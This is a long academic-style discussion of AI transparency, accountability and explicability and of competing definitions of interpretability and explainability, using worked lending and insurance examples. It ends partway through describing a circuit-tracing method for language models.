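Turilli and Floridi are most persuasive about verification. They call details of how information was produced "a necessary condition for verifying" that an organisation has kept to its principles. But an organisation could keep to its principles without disclosing those details. A credit model, for example, may treat every group fairly even if nobody can show that it does. Transparency therefore seems close to necessary for knowing that a system is fair, private or safe, but often only helpful for making it so. This difference probably shrinks over time, because people rarely fix faults they cannot detect. It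 is smallest for accountability, which consists largely of people finding out what happened and judging it.

### Transparency as a duty

On one Kantian view, transparency is an ethical principle in its own right. This view draws on the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, doing good and being just. Each duty is *prima facie*, meaning it binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Even then it does not disappear, so someone who breaks a promise to save a life may still owe an apology. Robert Audi later connected these duties with Kant's demand that people treat one another as ends and never merely as means.

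Defenders of transparency can combine these general duties to derive a more specific one, the duty to make things knowable to the people those things affect. Sharing knowledge does people good, and withholding it can be unjust. Those who take on public power also arguably make an implicit promise to be open about how they use it.

The duty has limits. A bank does not have to tell a curious customer what its fraud filter looks for, since refusing does not mistreat the customer and answering would help fraudsters. It should give a fuller explanation to a customer whose account the filter has frozen, because that person needs to know the reasons to challenge the decision.

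Defenders of this view have a good reply to Turilli and Floridi's first premise. Liberty is a value even though people can use it to do trivial or terrible things. Likewise, transparency can be an ethical principle even if some disclosures are pointless or harmful.

Both sides value transparency mainly for what it leads to, so they disagree less in practice than it first appears. They do disagree when secrecy seems to harm nothing else. Suppose a city uses an accurate and fair scoring system to decide which restaurants to inspect first, and hides the system's existence. To object, Turilli and Floridi would have to name some other principle that the secrecy damages. On the Kantian view, the city must justify the secrecy even if it damages no other principle.

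Lawyers have a similar disagreement about fair hearings. Williams and colleagues explain that "instrumentalists" value a fair procedure because it leads to better decisions, while "dignitarians" value it because it treats someone as a person, even if it makes no difference to the outcome. Williams and colleagues think both reasons apply to transparency, which seems right. But the dignitarian reason does not show that other values depend on transparency, because people could be owed openness even if accountability and safety were possible without it.

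### Explicability

Floridi later gave the enabling role to a broader idea called explicability, which appeared in the 2018 framework *AI4People*. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compared six prominent sets of AI principles, 47 in all, and found that most of the content fitted four principles from medical ethics: doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence), respecting autonomy, and justice. It added explicability as a fifth because the other four did not cover the need to understand AI and hold it to account. Explicability combines intelligibility, meaning that people can understand how an AI system works, with accountability, meaning that someone is responsible for the way it works.

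They argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. To ensure that AI does good and avoids harm, people must understand what good or harm it is doing. To decide whether to delegate a decision to an AI system, people need to know how it would act in their place. For AI to be just, they must know whom to hold accountable when something goes badly wrong, which requires an adequate understanding of why it happened.

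Only the last of these arguments clearly requires knowing how a system works. A hospital can compare death rates with and without an AI model to find out whether it saves lives, even if the model is a black box. A manager deciding whether to delegate a task to an AI system may learn more from its record on similar tasks than from a description of its internals. The first two arguments are good reasons to be transparent about a system's effects and behaviour, but weaker reasons to demand intelligibility in Floridi and Cowls's sense.

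In 2009 accountability was one of the values that transparency enables, but here it is part of the enabling principle, along with intelligibility. Combining the two keeps the list of principles short but makes it harder to ask whether one depends on the other. Floridi and Cowls's remark about justice suggests that accountability needs intelligibility. But if a company agreed in advance to pay for any damage its product causes, everyone would know who was responsible, even if nobody could explain how the product worked.

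Some bioethicists object that explicability is not a principle. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, discusses two versions. Ursin and colleagues argue that the original four principles already require doctors to explain themselves, since patients cannot give informed consent otherwise, and that a fifth principle adds nothing. Cortese and colleagues argue that if explicability is always tied to other principles, it is a condition for meeting them and not a principle in itself. Turilli and Floridi had made a similar claim about transparency.

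Adams replies that a principle does not have to be as general as possible. In their original form, the four principles of medical ethics were a middle level between rival moral theories and practical decisions, and explicability can work at that level too. Adams compares it with a "mutuality principle" that DeMarco proposed for bioethics, which requires people to try to prevent the other principles from conflicting. That principle is about the other four and cannot be derived from them. The reply is reasonable, though it mostly settles what should be called a "principle". Both sides agree that explicability matters because of the other values it serves.

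Adams's main example is a hypothetical case based on a real model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the training data, but only because hospitals had treated those patients especially aggressively in intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might send patients with asthma home.

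Doctors who know something about lungs could easily notice this error and have the model retrained. A more serious problem is that the model might contain other errors that nobody would notice. Adams thinks a doctor who knew this and used the model anyway would be acting irresponsibly, regardless of what happened to the patients with asthma. If so, using a model responsibly may require some understanding of it, even if the model would never have harmed anyone. This resembles the point about verification, since it concerns what the doctor has good reason to believe about the model.

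### From transparency to accountability and back

Williams and colleagues, who come mainly from law and computer science, complain that guidelines use words like "transparency" and "explainability" too abstractly for anyone to enforce them. They arrange the main concepts in an order:

1. **Transparency**: relevant information about the system is available from the start.
2. **Interpretability**: people can understand that information.
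3. **Explainability**: the operator selects from it and gives an account to someone in particular.
4. **Reviewability**: people outside can get the information they need, instead of relying on what the operator chose to include.
5. **Accountability**: someone has to answer for the system and may face consequences.

The operator "pushes" information out early in the sequence, and other people "pull" it from the operator later. Traceability, or record-keeping, continues through all the stages.

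The second stage presupposes the first by definition, because Williams and colleagues mostly use "interpretability" for how well people understand the information that transparency provides. The later stages depend less strictly on the earlier ones. An inspector with legal powers can demand records from a company that has published nothing and hold it to account. Williams and colleagues also cite Kroll and colleagues' point that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Outsiders can sometimes test the process in other ways, and the code may be too difficult to analyse. The sequence is therefore best read as a typical order in which the concepts build on one another, not as a set of strict requirements.

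Williams and colleagues put accountability last, but they argue that it gives the other concepts their force. One reason is that a duty of transparency is unlikely to have much practical effect if nobody can hold an organisation to account for breaching it.

The other reason is that different kinds of accountability require different information. Williams and colleagues ask who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why, and how. If a system causes harm and the company investigates internally, the engineers must tell their managers what the system was supposed to do and what happened, in terms the managers can follow. In a criminal trial, a lay jury may have to understand the evidence, and rules about disclosure and the burden of proof determine who must supply it.

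This is compatible with Turilli and Floridi's claim that accountability depends on information, even though Williams and colleagues say that getting the information depends on accountability. If each were strictly necessary for the other in the same sense, neither could begin. But Turilli and Floridi are describing the information people need to judge an organisation's conduct, while Williams and colleagues are describing what makes the organisation provide that information.

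A food inspector, for instance, needs a restaurant's temperature records to judge whether it stored meat safely, and the restaurant keeps those records because the inspector can fine it if they are missing. The inspector can see that a record is missing without knowing anything about the fridge, and so needs very little information to start holding the restaurant accountable. A falsified record is much harder to detect, which is one reason to find out how the restaurant produced its figures.

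Some transparency can exist without accountability to enforce it, since organisations sometimes disclose things by choice. Turilli and Floridi mention "ethical banks" that publish the principles behind their investments, partly to attract customers. But an organisation that discloses voluntarily can leave out whatever would embarrass it, so accountability usually seems to make transparency more reliable and more complete.

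Turilli and Floridi tell organisations to decide case by case what to disclose, but say little about how. The six questions are a practical way to decide, at least when the aim is accountability.

Accountability can also discourage disclosure if it involves punishment. Sturges describes South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, set up under a 1995 Act of Parliament, as a national exercise in transparency. The Commission could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed the politically motivated abuses they had committed under apartheid. Perpetrators who expected a prison sentence would have had a strong reason to stay silent, so the Commission gave up some punishment in exchange for information. Whether it held those people to account depends on whether accountability requires punishment or only requires people to explain in public what they did.

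## Interpretability and explainability: how the two are told apart

Researchers disagree about how interpretability differs from explainability. Some use the words as synonyms, some treat one as a kind of the other, and those who separate them draw the line in different places. The definition affects how much a company would have to disclose. The company would probably have to reveal a system's steps if the system counts as explainable only when people can follow them, but it may be able to reveal much less if a reason given after the decision is enough.

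*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of research on explainable AI, argues that the loose vocabulary helps defenders of the field evade criticism. For instance, a researcher whose method does not show how a model works could reply that the method was only meant to give users a reason.

In *GFGE*, which proposes one framework for describing different explanation methods, Zhong (2026) finds three positions in earlier work. Some authors hold that a model's visible workings can explain its outputs by default, so every interpretable model is also explainable. Others hold the converse, that every explainable model is interpretable but some interpretable models do not yield valid explanations. Many surveys use the two terms interchangeably. Zhong says the first group makes interpretability a "prerequisite" for explainability, but the word fits the second view better, because it implies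 that every explainable model must be interpretable.

The terms are easy to mix up. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, presented a well-known taxonomy from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) with explainability at the top and interpretability underneath. Lipton's umbrella term is interpretability, and they added footnotes to the chapter's preprint after publication to correct the error. They had also quoted Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability as a definition of explainability. The footnotes change the labels but leave the chapter's advice to teachers unchanged, which may be why the mistakes were hard to spot.

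### A rule for lending

Suppose a bank decides on loans with the rule

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income in tens of thousands} - 3 \times \text{missed payments} + \text{years at address}$$

and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant who earns 30,000, has missed two payments and has lived at the same address for four years scores $6 - 6 + 4 = 4$, so the bank refuses the loan.

Anyone who can do the arithmetic can follow this rule from the application to the refusal. To give the applicant a reason, the bank also has to choose a comparison, and the formula does not determine which one. The bank would probably say "you missed two payments", and those did lower the score by six points. They account for the whole difference between this applicant and someone with the same income and address history but a clean record. If the comparison is instead with someone who also missed two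 payments but earns 60,000, income accounts for the whole difference. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that not all explanations are contrastive in this way. The full calculation is a plausible example of a non-contrastive explanation, since it explains the score of 4 without comparing the applicant with anyone.

The bank could also say what would change the result. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would score 7 and get the loan. Another year at the same address or another 5,000 of income would also be enough, since each brings the score to exactly 5. Researchers call such statements counterfactual explanations. They can be more useful than a reason, because the applicant cannot undo a missed payment but can wait a year. A clerk who had never seen the formula could find these explanations by submitting trial applications.

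The formula is a global explanation, because it covers every applicant. A local explanation covers one decision or a limited group of them. For people who earn 30,000 and have lived at their address for four years, for example, the formula reduces to

$$\text{score} = 10 - 3 \times \text{missed payments},$$

so the bank approves those who have missed at most one payment. This is simpler than the full rule and perfectly accurate, but only for that group. Someone with the same four years and an income of 50,000 could miss three payments and still get a loan.

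A person can keep the whole lending formula in mind. Mittelstadt thinks this kind of global understanding is currently practical only for fairly simple models. People may still be able to understand more complex models one part at a time, such as one branch of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by applying a series of tests.

### Interpretability as the umbrella term

Lipton noticed that many papers called their models interpretable but few defined the word. He concluded that it covers several distinct ideas, which fall into two broad groups. One is transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model works. Ethics frameworks use "transparency" more broadly and can also apply it to a company or a procedure. The other group is post hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works.

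Lipton divides transparency into three kinds. A model has *simulatability* if a person could work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. The lending rule easily meets this standard, but a rule of the same form with ten thousand inputs would not. A large decision tree is a less clear case, because the whole tree may be too big for anyone to survey even when the path one application takes through it is short.

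*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. In the lending rule, the number 3 is the penalty for each missed payment. Lipton warns that interpreting parameters this way can mislead. In a model of flu risk, vaccination might seem to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone could therefore understand what a weight does in the calculation and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

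*Algorithmic transparency* is about the training procedure. If a bank fitted a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs as the lending rule does, its statisticians could prove that training will reach a unique solution. Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee in advance that the methods for training deep networks would work on a new problem.

A model can have one of these properties without the others, so Lipton rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs that engineers have heavily processed, and these may mean little to anyone else. A network can often work from raw inputs that people recognise. In such cases, the linear model has more algorithmic transparency but less decomposability than the network.

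Post hoc explanations include written reasons, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, and similar past cases. For example, a system may support a diagnosis by showing tumours that resemble the patient's. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this post hoc sense. A loan officer can say why she refused an application, but neither she nor anyone else can trace the steps her brain took.

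Lipton recommends that anyone who calls a model interpretable say in which sense. This is good advice, but it leaves the word so broad that it could cover both a model whose every step people can follow and a black box that comes with a written reason.

### Models built to be understood

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "interpretable" much more narrowly, for a model whose designers restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people already know about the subject. Rudin thinks there can be no all-purpose definition, because the useful restrictions vary by field. For data in tables, a model with very few inputs is often easiest to understand. A lighter restriction might require only that a credit score never falls when income rises, and leave the rest of the model as complicated as before.

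By contrast, Rudin says that an "explanation", as researchers most often use the word, is a second model that imitates most of a black box's behaviour. If the bank used a neural network and the lending formula reproduced nearly all of the network's decisions, the formula would be an explanation of the network. If the bank used the formula to make the decisions, the formula would be an interpretable model. People could follow the formula equally well in both cases, but it would be the calculation that decided their loans only in the second.

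Rudin would prefer to call these imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because they may rely on different inputs from the original. Leaving aside how faithful they are in practice, the objection to the word "explanation" is fair, because a customer who hears it will reasonably expect to learn what the bank's system did.

### Other places to draw the line

Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" for questions about how a model functions or how it produced a particular output, "transparency" for how people designed and tested the system and who governs it, and "traceability" for the records an investigator would need. If the bank published the lending formula but not its reasons for setting the penalty at 3, the formula would be interpretable, but the bank would not be very transparent in Mittelstadt's sense. The formula would be fully transparent in Lipton's sense, so two people could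 agree on every fact about the bank and still disagree about whether to call it transparent.

In the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), transparency can answer what happened in a system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a technical paper on rating the credibility of websites, follows another common convention that is nearly the opposite. It uses "interpretability" for how well people understand a model's internal mechanics and "explainability" for the ability to give a reason for an output afterwards. The paper's system produces a justification at each stage, but the paper does not evaluate the quality of these justifications.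 If producing justifications is enough for explainability, a system can be explainable even if no one has checked its explanations.

International standards bodies chose explainability as the umbrella term. In Technical Specification 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and define explainability as a property of an AI system that enables a given audience to understand the reasons for its behaviour. The definition sensibly makes explainability relative to an audience.

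It is less clear what counts as a reason. In the ISO/IEC draft of March 2025, a reason can be either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which is enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part. A bank whose network refused someone because of their address history could then give their low income as the reason, if that would have been sufficient grounds for refusal. Most applicants would probably feel misled if they found out.

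Physicists also use the distinction, because they want to learn about nature from models. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, say that interpretability concerns a model's structure, while explainability concerns how that structure relates to existing scientific knowledge. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, but it would describe the world wrongly. If a physicist could see which patterns a layer of an image network responds to but couldn't connect them to anything in physics, Gambhir and colleagues would call that layer interpretable but not explainable. They think a model generally can't be explainable without being interpretable, because scientists must identify some part or behaviour of a model before they can relate it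 to what they know.

Other definitions focus on the people involved. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the data behind language models, calls interpretability a passive property of a model and explainability an active process of producing reasons. Zhong uses "interpretability" for how well an observer can make sense of something, and "explainability" for the capacity to construct and communicate an account that makes it understandable. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, applies "interpretable" to explanations rather than models, and accepts that an interpretable explanation may not be faithful to the network.

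Philosophers of science also disagree on how to tell the two apart. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable, and that interpreting a network means turning an explanation of it into a more understandable one. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, prefer to treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as equivalent.

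| Who | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Umbrella term for understanding a model's mechanism and for post hoc explanation | Not a separate category |
| Rudin | A model's form is restricted enough for people to use or understand it | A second model imitates a black box |
| Mittelstadt | How a model functions or produced an output | Ways of conveying this to people |
| NIST | Why the system made a decision, and what it means to the user | How the system made it |
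| *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* | How well people understand the internal mechanics | Ability to give a reason for an output afterwards |
| ISO/IEC | Falls under explainability | Umbrella term: an audience can comprehend the reasons for behaviour |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Understanding a model's structure | Relating that structure to scientific knowledge |
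| Hohensinner and colleagues | Passive property of a model | Active process of producing reasons |
| Zhong | An observer can make sense of something | Someone can construct and communicate an account of it |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Someone can make an explanation more understandable | An explanation exists |
| Beisbart and Räz | How well people understand a model and its behaviour | The same |

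### Explaining without understanding

Erasmus and colleagues respond to a worry about medical AI. Many people believe that more accurate networks have to be more complex, that more complex networks are less explainable, and that doctors cannot judge whether to trust a system nobody can explain. If all this were true, making a system more accurate would make its trustworthiness harder to assess. Erasmus and colleagues find this odd, since accuracy should count in a system's favour.

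Rudin denies that accuracy usually requires complexity when the inputs are meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. Erasmus and colleagues instead deny that complexity makes a network less explainable.

They rely on theories of explanation that philosophers developed long before deep learning. According to Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 theory, to explain an event is to deduce it from particular facts and at least one law. For example, the law that magnets attract steel and the fact that someone brought a magnet close to a steel ball together explain why the ball moved. In other theories, an explanation cites statistical laws, causes or the working parts of a mechanism.

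Extra detail does not spoil such a deduction. A physicist could replace the simple law about magnets with several more precise laws about forces and motion. Let $L$ be the simple law, $E$ the particular facts and $x$ the event. If $L$ and $E$ together imply $x$, and the more detailed laws $L_1, \dots, L_n$ together imply $L$, then

$$L_1, \dots, L_n, E \;\Rightarrow\; x.$$

The new explanation is longer and harder to follow, but it is still an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues argue that the same is true of the other theories. For example, a new statistical fact may change an event's probability, but the event still has a statistical explanation, and a mechanism is still a mechanism when it has more parts.

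Erasmus and colleagues then apply this to a network that assesses the density of breast tissue, which is a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained the 18-layer network on 41,479 mammograms. When a hospital tried it, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time across four categories of density. To explain why it labelled a particular image "dense", someone could list the numbers that encode the image, every connection and weight, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The label follows from these by calculation. Erasmus and colleagues count this list as an explanation, even though nobody could take it all in.

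Complexity can prevent understanding. They hold that understanding something requires an explanation of it and a further condition that depends partly on the person, such as being able to grasp the explanation. For example, an engineer may understand an explanation of the network that a radiologist cannot follow. People can therefore explain things they do not understand. If there is a trade-off, it is between accuracy and understandability.

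Interpretation is a way of dealing with this problem. It starts with an explanation that someone finds hard to understand and produces another that is easier. Erasmus and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- **Narrowing the scope.** An explanation is local relative to another if it covers only some of what the other explains. The rule for people who earn 30,000 and have lived at their address for four years is local relative to the bank's full formula. Their own example restricts Newton's law from all pairs of planets to pairs that include Earth.
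- **Approximating.** Researchers can replace a network $f$ with a simpler model $g$ that gives similar outputs, for example by making $\int (f(x) - g(x))^2\,dx$ small. A decision tree can in principle come as close to a network as anyone wants, but accurate trees tend to be very large, so the gain in understanding may disappear.
- **Restating.** A new explanation may have exactly the same structure as the old one but a more familiar form, like a translation into the reader's own language.

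They also call an interpretation partial if it gives a new explanation of the same fact, perhaps by finding a shorter proof, and total if it changes every part of the explanation, including the description of the fact.

This describes well what researchers do when they simplify a model, but it is less convincing as an account of explainability. On this view, any deterministic program is explainable, because its output follows from its code and inputs. A bank that published its model's millions of weights would fully meet a demand for explainability, even though its customers would be no better informed. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that people who make this demand want understanding and should ask for that instead.

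Beisbart and Räz object that the distinction is rather "stipulative", meaning that it gives the words new senses instead of capturing how people use them. Computer scientists work hard to achieve explainability, which suggests that they do not mean something every network already has. They also normally begin with a model they want to understand, not an explanation they want to interpret. This second point may not weaken Erasmus and colleagues' position much, since they hold that a researcher who has the weights and the inputs already has an explanation, even if the researcher would not call it one. The first seems more damaging, because laws and guidelines take the word from ordinary speech and from computer science, where explainability is something that has to be achieved.

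Both sides agree that the difficulty is what people can understand. Beisbart and Räz suggest defining both words in terms of understanding and using philosophical work on understanding to say more precisely what is missing. They also suggest that interpretability may involve understanding a whole subject, as someone understands a city, and not only knowing why a particular thing happened.

### Krishnan's objection

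The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the search for definitions is a distraction. In her view, "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, and people want interpretability so that they can justify relying on a model, find and correct discrimination, or combine a model's output with human judgment. Krishnan thinks people can state these goals without mentioning interpretability and should pursue them directly.

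Campaigners who suspect that a bank discriminates against an ethnic minority could compare how often it refuses loans to people from different ethnic groups who are equally likely to repay. They would not need to decide whether the bank's model is interpretable, and arguing about the word would delay the comparison.

Lipton's analysis partly supports Krishnan. Lipton suggests that people demand interpretability when the goal of training differs from what they care about, as when an employer wants to hire lawfully and fairly but trains a model only to predict productivity. In some of these cases, he recommends changing the training goal or the measure of success. If that works, people may no longer need to interpret the model for that purpose.

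Erasmus and colleagues accept that these problems may have other solutions, but deny that this is a reason to stop defining interpretability, especially since people so often confuse it with other things. Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". Interpretability may be valuable in itself, because understanding is one of the aims of science. It may also be an all-purpose means, like money, which is worth having even though people want it for what it helps them get.

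The comparison with money is only partly convincing. Money is useful because shops accept the same currency for bread and for shoes, but Lipton's work suggests that there are several kinds of interpretability, and one that serves one goal may be useless for another. For example, campaigners cannot use a proof that training reaches a unique solution to find out whether a bank discriminates.

Still, people who pursue a goal directly often end up needing interpretability. If the campaigners found a gap between groups, the bank would have to find the cause. It could see from the lending formula that the points for years at an address put recent immigrants at a disadvantage, but with a black box it might know that something was wrong without knowing what to change. Krishnan is right that people should start with the problem they want to solve, but they will then often need to say what kind of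 understanding would help, and clear definitions make that easier.

### Removing the names of the inputs

Now suppose the bank publishes its lending rule without saying what the inputs are:

$$\text{score} = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3.$$

The applicant learns that $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ and $x_3 = 4$, and that the bank approves scores of 5 or more. The applicant can still calculate the score of 4, predict the bank's decision for any other set of numbers, and even work out that reducing $x_2$ by one would raise the score to 7.

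But the applicant no longer has a usable reason. "Your $x_2$ was too high" is true, but $x_2$ could be the number of missed payments or the number of children. Someone who had missed only one payment would not notice that the bank had recorded two. An auditor could check the arithmetic but not whether the bank was allowed to use that information.

The definitions lead to different conclusions about this case. Under Lipton's, the rule is still simulatable but no longer decomposable, since he says that decomposability requires inputs that are not anonymous. Gambhir and colleagues would presumably call the rule interpretable but not explainable, because nobody outside the bank can connect its terms with anything known about borrowers. For Erasmus and colleagues, the refusal is still explainable, and restoring the names would be an interpretation. They discuss a similar case in which an explanation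 of a medical network contains an unknown variable $v$, and someone later finds out that $v$ stands for tissue that looks white on an X-ray. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the answer depends on the audience, since the bank's own staff know what $x_2$ is.

The opposite case is a neural network with familiar inputs but a calculation that nobody can follow. A clerk resubmits the application with one missed payment instead of two, and the network approves it. The bank can then truthfully tell the applicant that one fewer missed payment would have changed the result. This explanation is limited, but the applicant can understand it, and the bank can give it without knowing the network's steps. Gambhir and colleagues would say that testing a model this way already interprets it to some degree. That fits their definition, but it stretches "interpretability" to cover experiments done without looking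 inside the model.

From here on, interpretability again means following a model's own steps, and explainability means giving people true reasons they can understand, by any method. The formula with unnamed inputs is therefore highly interpretable, but the bank's decisions are barely explainable to the applicant until someone names the inputs. The network's decisions are partly explainable even though the network itself is hardly interpretable.

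Interpretability and explainability both come in degrees and depend on the person. Under this convention neither has to come first, whereas Gambhir and colleagues treat explainability as a second step after interpretability. A post hoc explanation contributes to explainability only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning it describes what actually produced the output. This makes the convention stricter than the ISO/IEC draft, because if a system refused a loan for one reason, a different reason that would have justified the refusal does not explain it.

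## Whether disclosure makes a system interpretable or explainable

Language models whose weights anyone can download are still black boxes, which is fairly direct evidence that disclosure is not enough for interpretability. Hohensinner and colleagues call these open-weight models and distinguish them from closed-weight models, whose owners give no access to the internals. Many models fall between the two.

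### Published weights

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters. Reading one per second would take more than 31,000 years and reveal very little, because the effect of each parameter depends on the others.

A downloadable model is still useful to experts. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that people who run a model on their own computers can study its parameters in depth. They can record every neuron's activity as the model processes a sentence, or change a weight and see what happens. Users of a closed model can usually only send it text and read the reply.

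The weights also reveal little about where a model's knowledge came from. Training turns text into parameters that do not link back to the original documents, so nobody can use the weights to trace a false statement to the page it came from. Publishing the training data would help researchers investigate, but they would have a lot to search. FineWeb, a single collection of web text, contains up to 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words).

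Transparency, as Hayes and colleagues define it, can be sufficient for interpretability where disclosure is not, but only because their definition requires the information to be understandable. If an audience has enough understandable information to follow a model's steps, the model is already interpretable to that audience. On this reading, the first link in the argument is true by definition, and a company can't use it to decide what to publish.

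### Simple rules that stay secret

Suppose a car insurer scores drivers with a short formula and treats it as a trade secret. The model is interpretable to the insurer's staff, who can follow every step, but not to customers, who have never seen it. A model can therefore be simple enough for anyone to understand without being interpretable to the people it affects. Customers need the formula to follow the model, but the insurer can give it to them without making it public.

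Customers could even work out the formula themselves if it is simple enough. Suppose they know that it has the form

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b$$

and that the insurer tells applicants their exact scores. Four well-chosen test applications would give four equations, which is enough to find the three weights and the constant. If the insurer answers only "yes" or "no", customers would need many more attempts, and if they do not know what the inputs are, they may never succeed.

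American courts have used a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reported that the score was racially biased, and computer scientists have partly reconstructed the model behind it. But without the actual model, outsiders cannot settle whether the score is biased or tell how easy the model is to follow.

### Explanations from queries alone

A clerk can find counterfactual explanations of loan decisions by resubmitting applications, and an analyst can do the same more systematically. Suppose the insurer replaces its formula with a neural network, which refuses a driver who covers 18,000 kilometres a year and has made two claims. With no access to the weights, the analyst could proceed as follows:

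1. Submit the driver's real details, $x$, and confirm the refusal.
2. Submit many altered versions, $x'$, and keep the ones the network accepts.
3. Measure how far each accepted version is from the real details. One common measure divides the change in each input by a typical spread, $s_j$, so that kilometres and claims are comparable:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{s_j}.$$

4. Report the accepted version with the smallest distance.

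Suppose the network would accept the driver with one claim instead of two, or with 12,000 kilometres instead of 18,000. If the analyst uses spreads of one claim and 5,000 kilometres, the distances are 1 and 1.2, so the explanation is that one fewer claim would have changed the result. If the mileage spread is 8,000 kilometres, the mileage distance falls to 0.75, and the explanation is that driving 6,000 fewer kilometres would have changed the result. Both explanations are true, but the driver may be given only one.

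A counterfactual explanation is faithful in a narrow sense, since the output does depend on the input it names. It doesn't show how the network used that input or whether the same change would help another driver. The analyst can also miss an input that only the insurer controls. If the insurer added a credit record from another company before the network runs, testing with mileage and claims would not reveal what the record contributed.

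A local imitation model describes how outputs change around one case. The analyst creates many variations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the driver's details, submits them all and records the network's outputs $f(z_i)$. Each variation gets a weight $\pi_i$, which is larger the closer it is to the real driver. The analyst then looks for a simple model $g$, often a linear formula, that makes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2$$

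as small as possible. The coefficients of $g$ serve as the explanation. They might indicate, for instance, that each extra claim raises the predicted risk by four percentage points.

The result depends on how large an area the analyst samples. Suppose the network's estimate of a driver's risk, in percent, varies with age $a$ as

$$10 + \frac{(a-50)^2}{100}.$$

The estimate is 19% at age 20, 10% at 50 and 19% at 80. A straight line fitted to ages around 25 falls by half a percentage point a year, and one fitted around 75 rises by the same amount. A line fitted evenly to all ages from 20 to 80 is flat, which suggests that age does not matter. Mittelstadt describes this as a trade-off between how much insight an imitation gives, how simple it is and how much of the original model it covers.

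Some variations also describe impossible people, such as a 19-year-old who has held a licence for twenty years. The network's training data included no such drivers, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, and the imitation will reproduce those outputs.

Rudin argues that an imitation can never be completely faithful, because it would then be the same as the original model and nobody would need the original. This is a good argument against treating an imitation as a full account of the network, but it is weaker against a modest claim about one driver, because the analyst can try new variations and report how often the two models agree. Even perfect agreement would show only that the models give the same outputs, which they could do by different methods. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately make post hoc explanations misleading.

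Mittelstadt recommends treating imitation models as tools for deriving explanatory statements, not as explanations themselves. This seems right, because people can test a claim such as "near your age, the network's estimate of risk falls with each year", but they can easily assume too much from a table of coefficients.

These methods need access to the model's behaviour, but they do not require the owner to disclose its internals. A driver who receives one refusal letter cannot run a thousand tests, so they have to rely on the insurer or on someone the insurer allows to test the network.

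### Tracing the computation inside a language model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same output. For example, a language model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have memorised a similar sentence, or it may first have identified the state as Texas.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method for investigating such questions. Individual neurons are a poor place to start, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, therefore study the model through a more readable substitute:

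1. They train a replacement for the parts of the model that process information at each token. The replacement consists of "features", which often correspond to recognisable ideas such as Texas. Training rewards it for reproducing the outputs of the original parts with few features active at once.
2. For a particular prompt, they add corrections wherever the replacement differs from the original, so that the final outputs match exactly. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and hold them fixed.
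3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection.
4. They draw these contributions as a graph and remove the less important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes but reduces the behaviour explained by only about 20%.
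5. They label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group the ones with similar roles.
6. They suppress or boost groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

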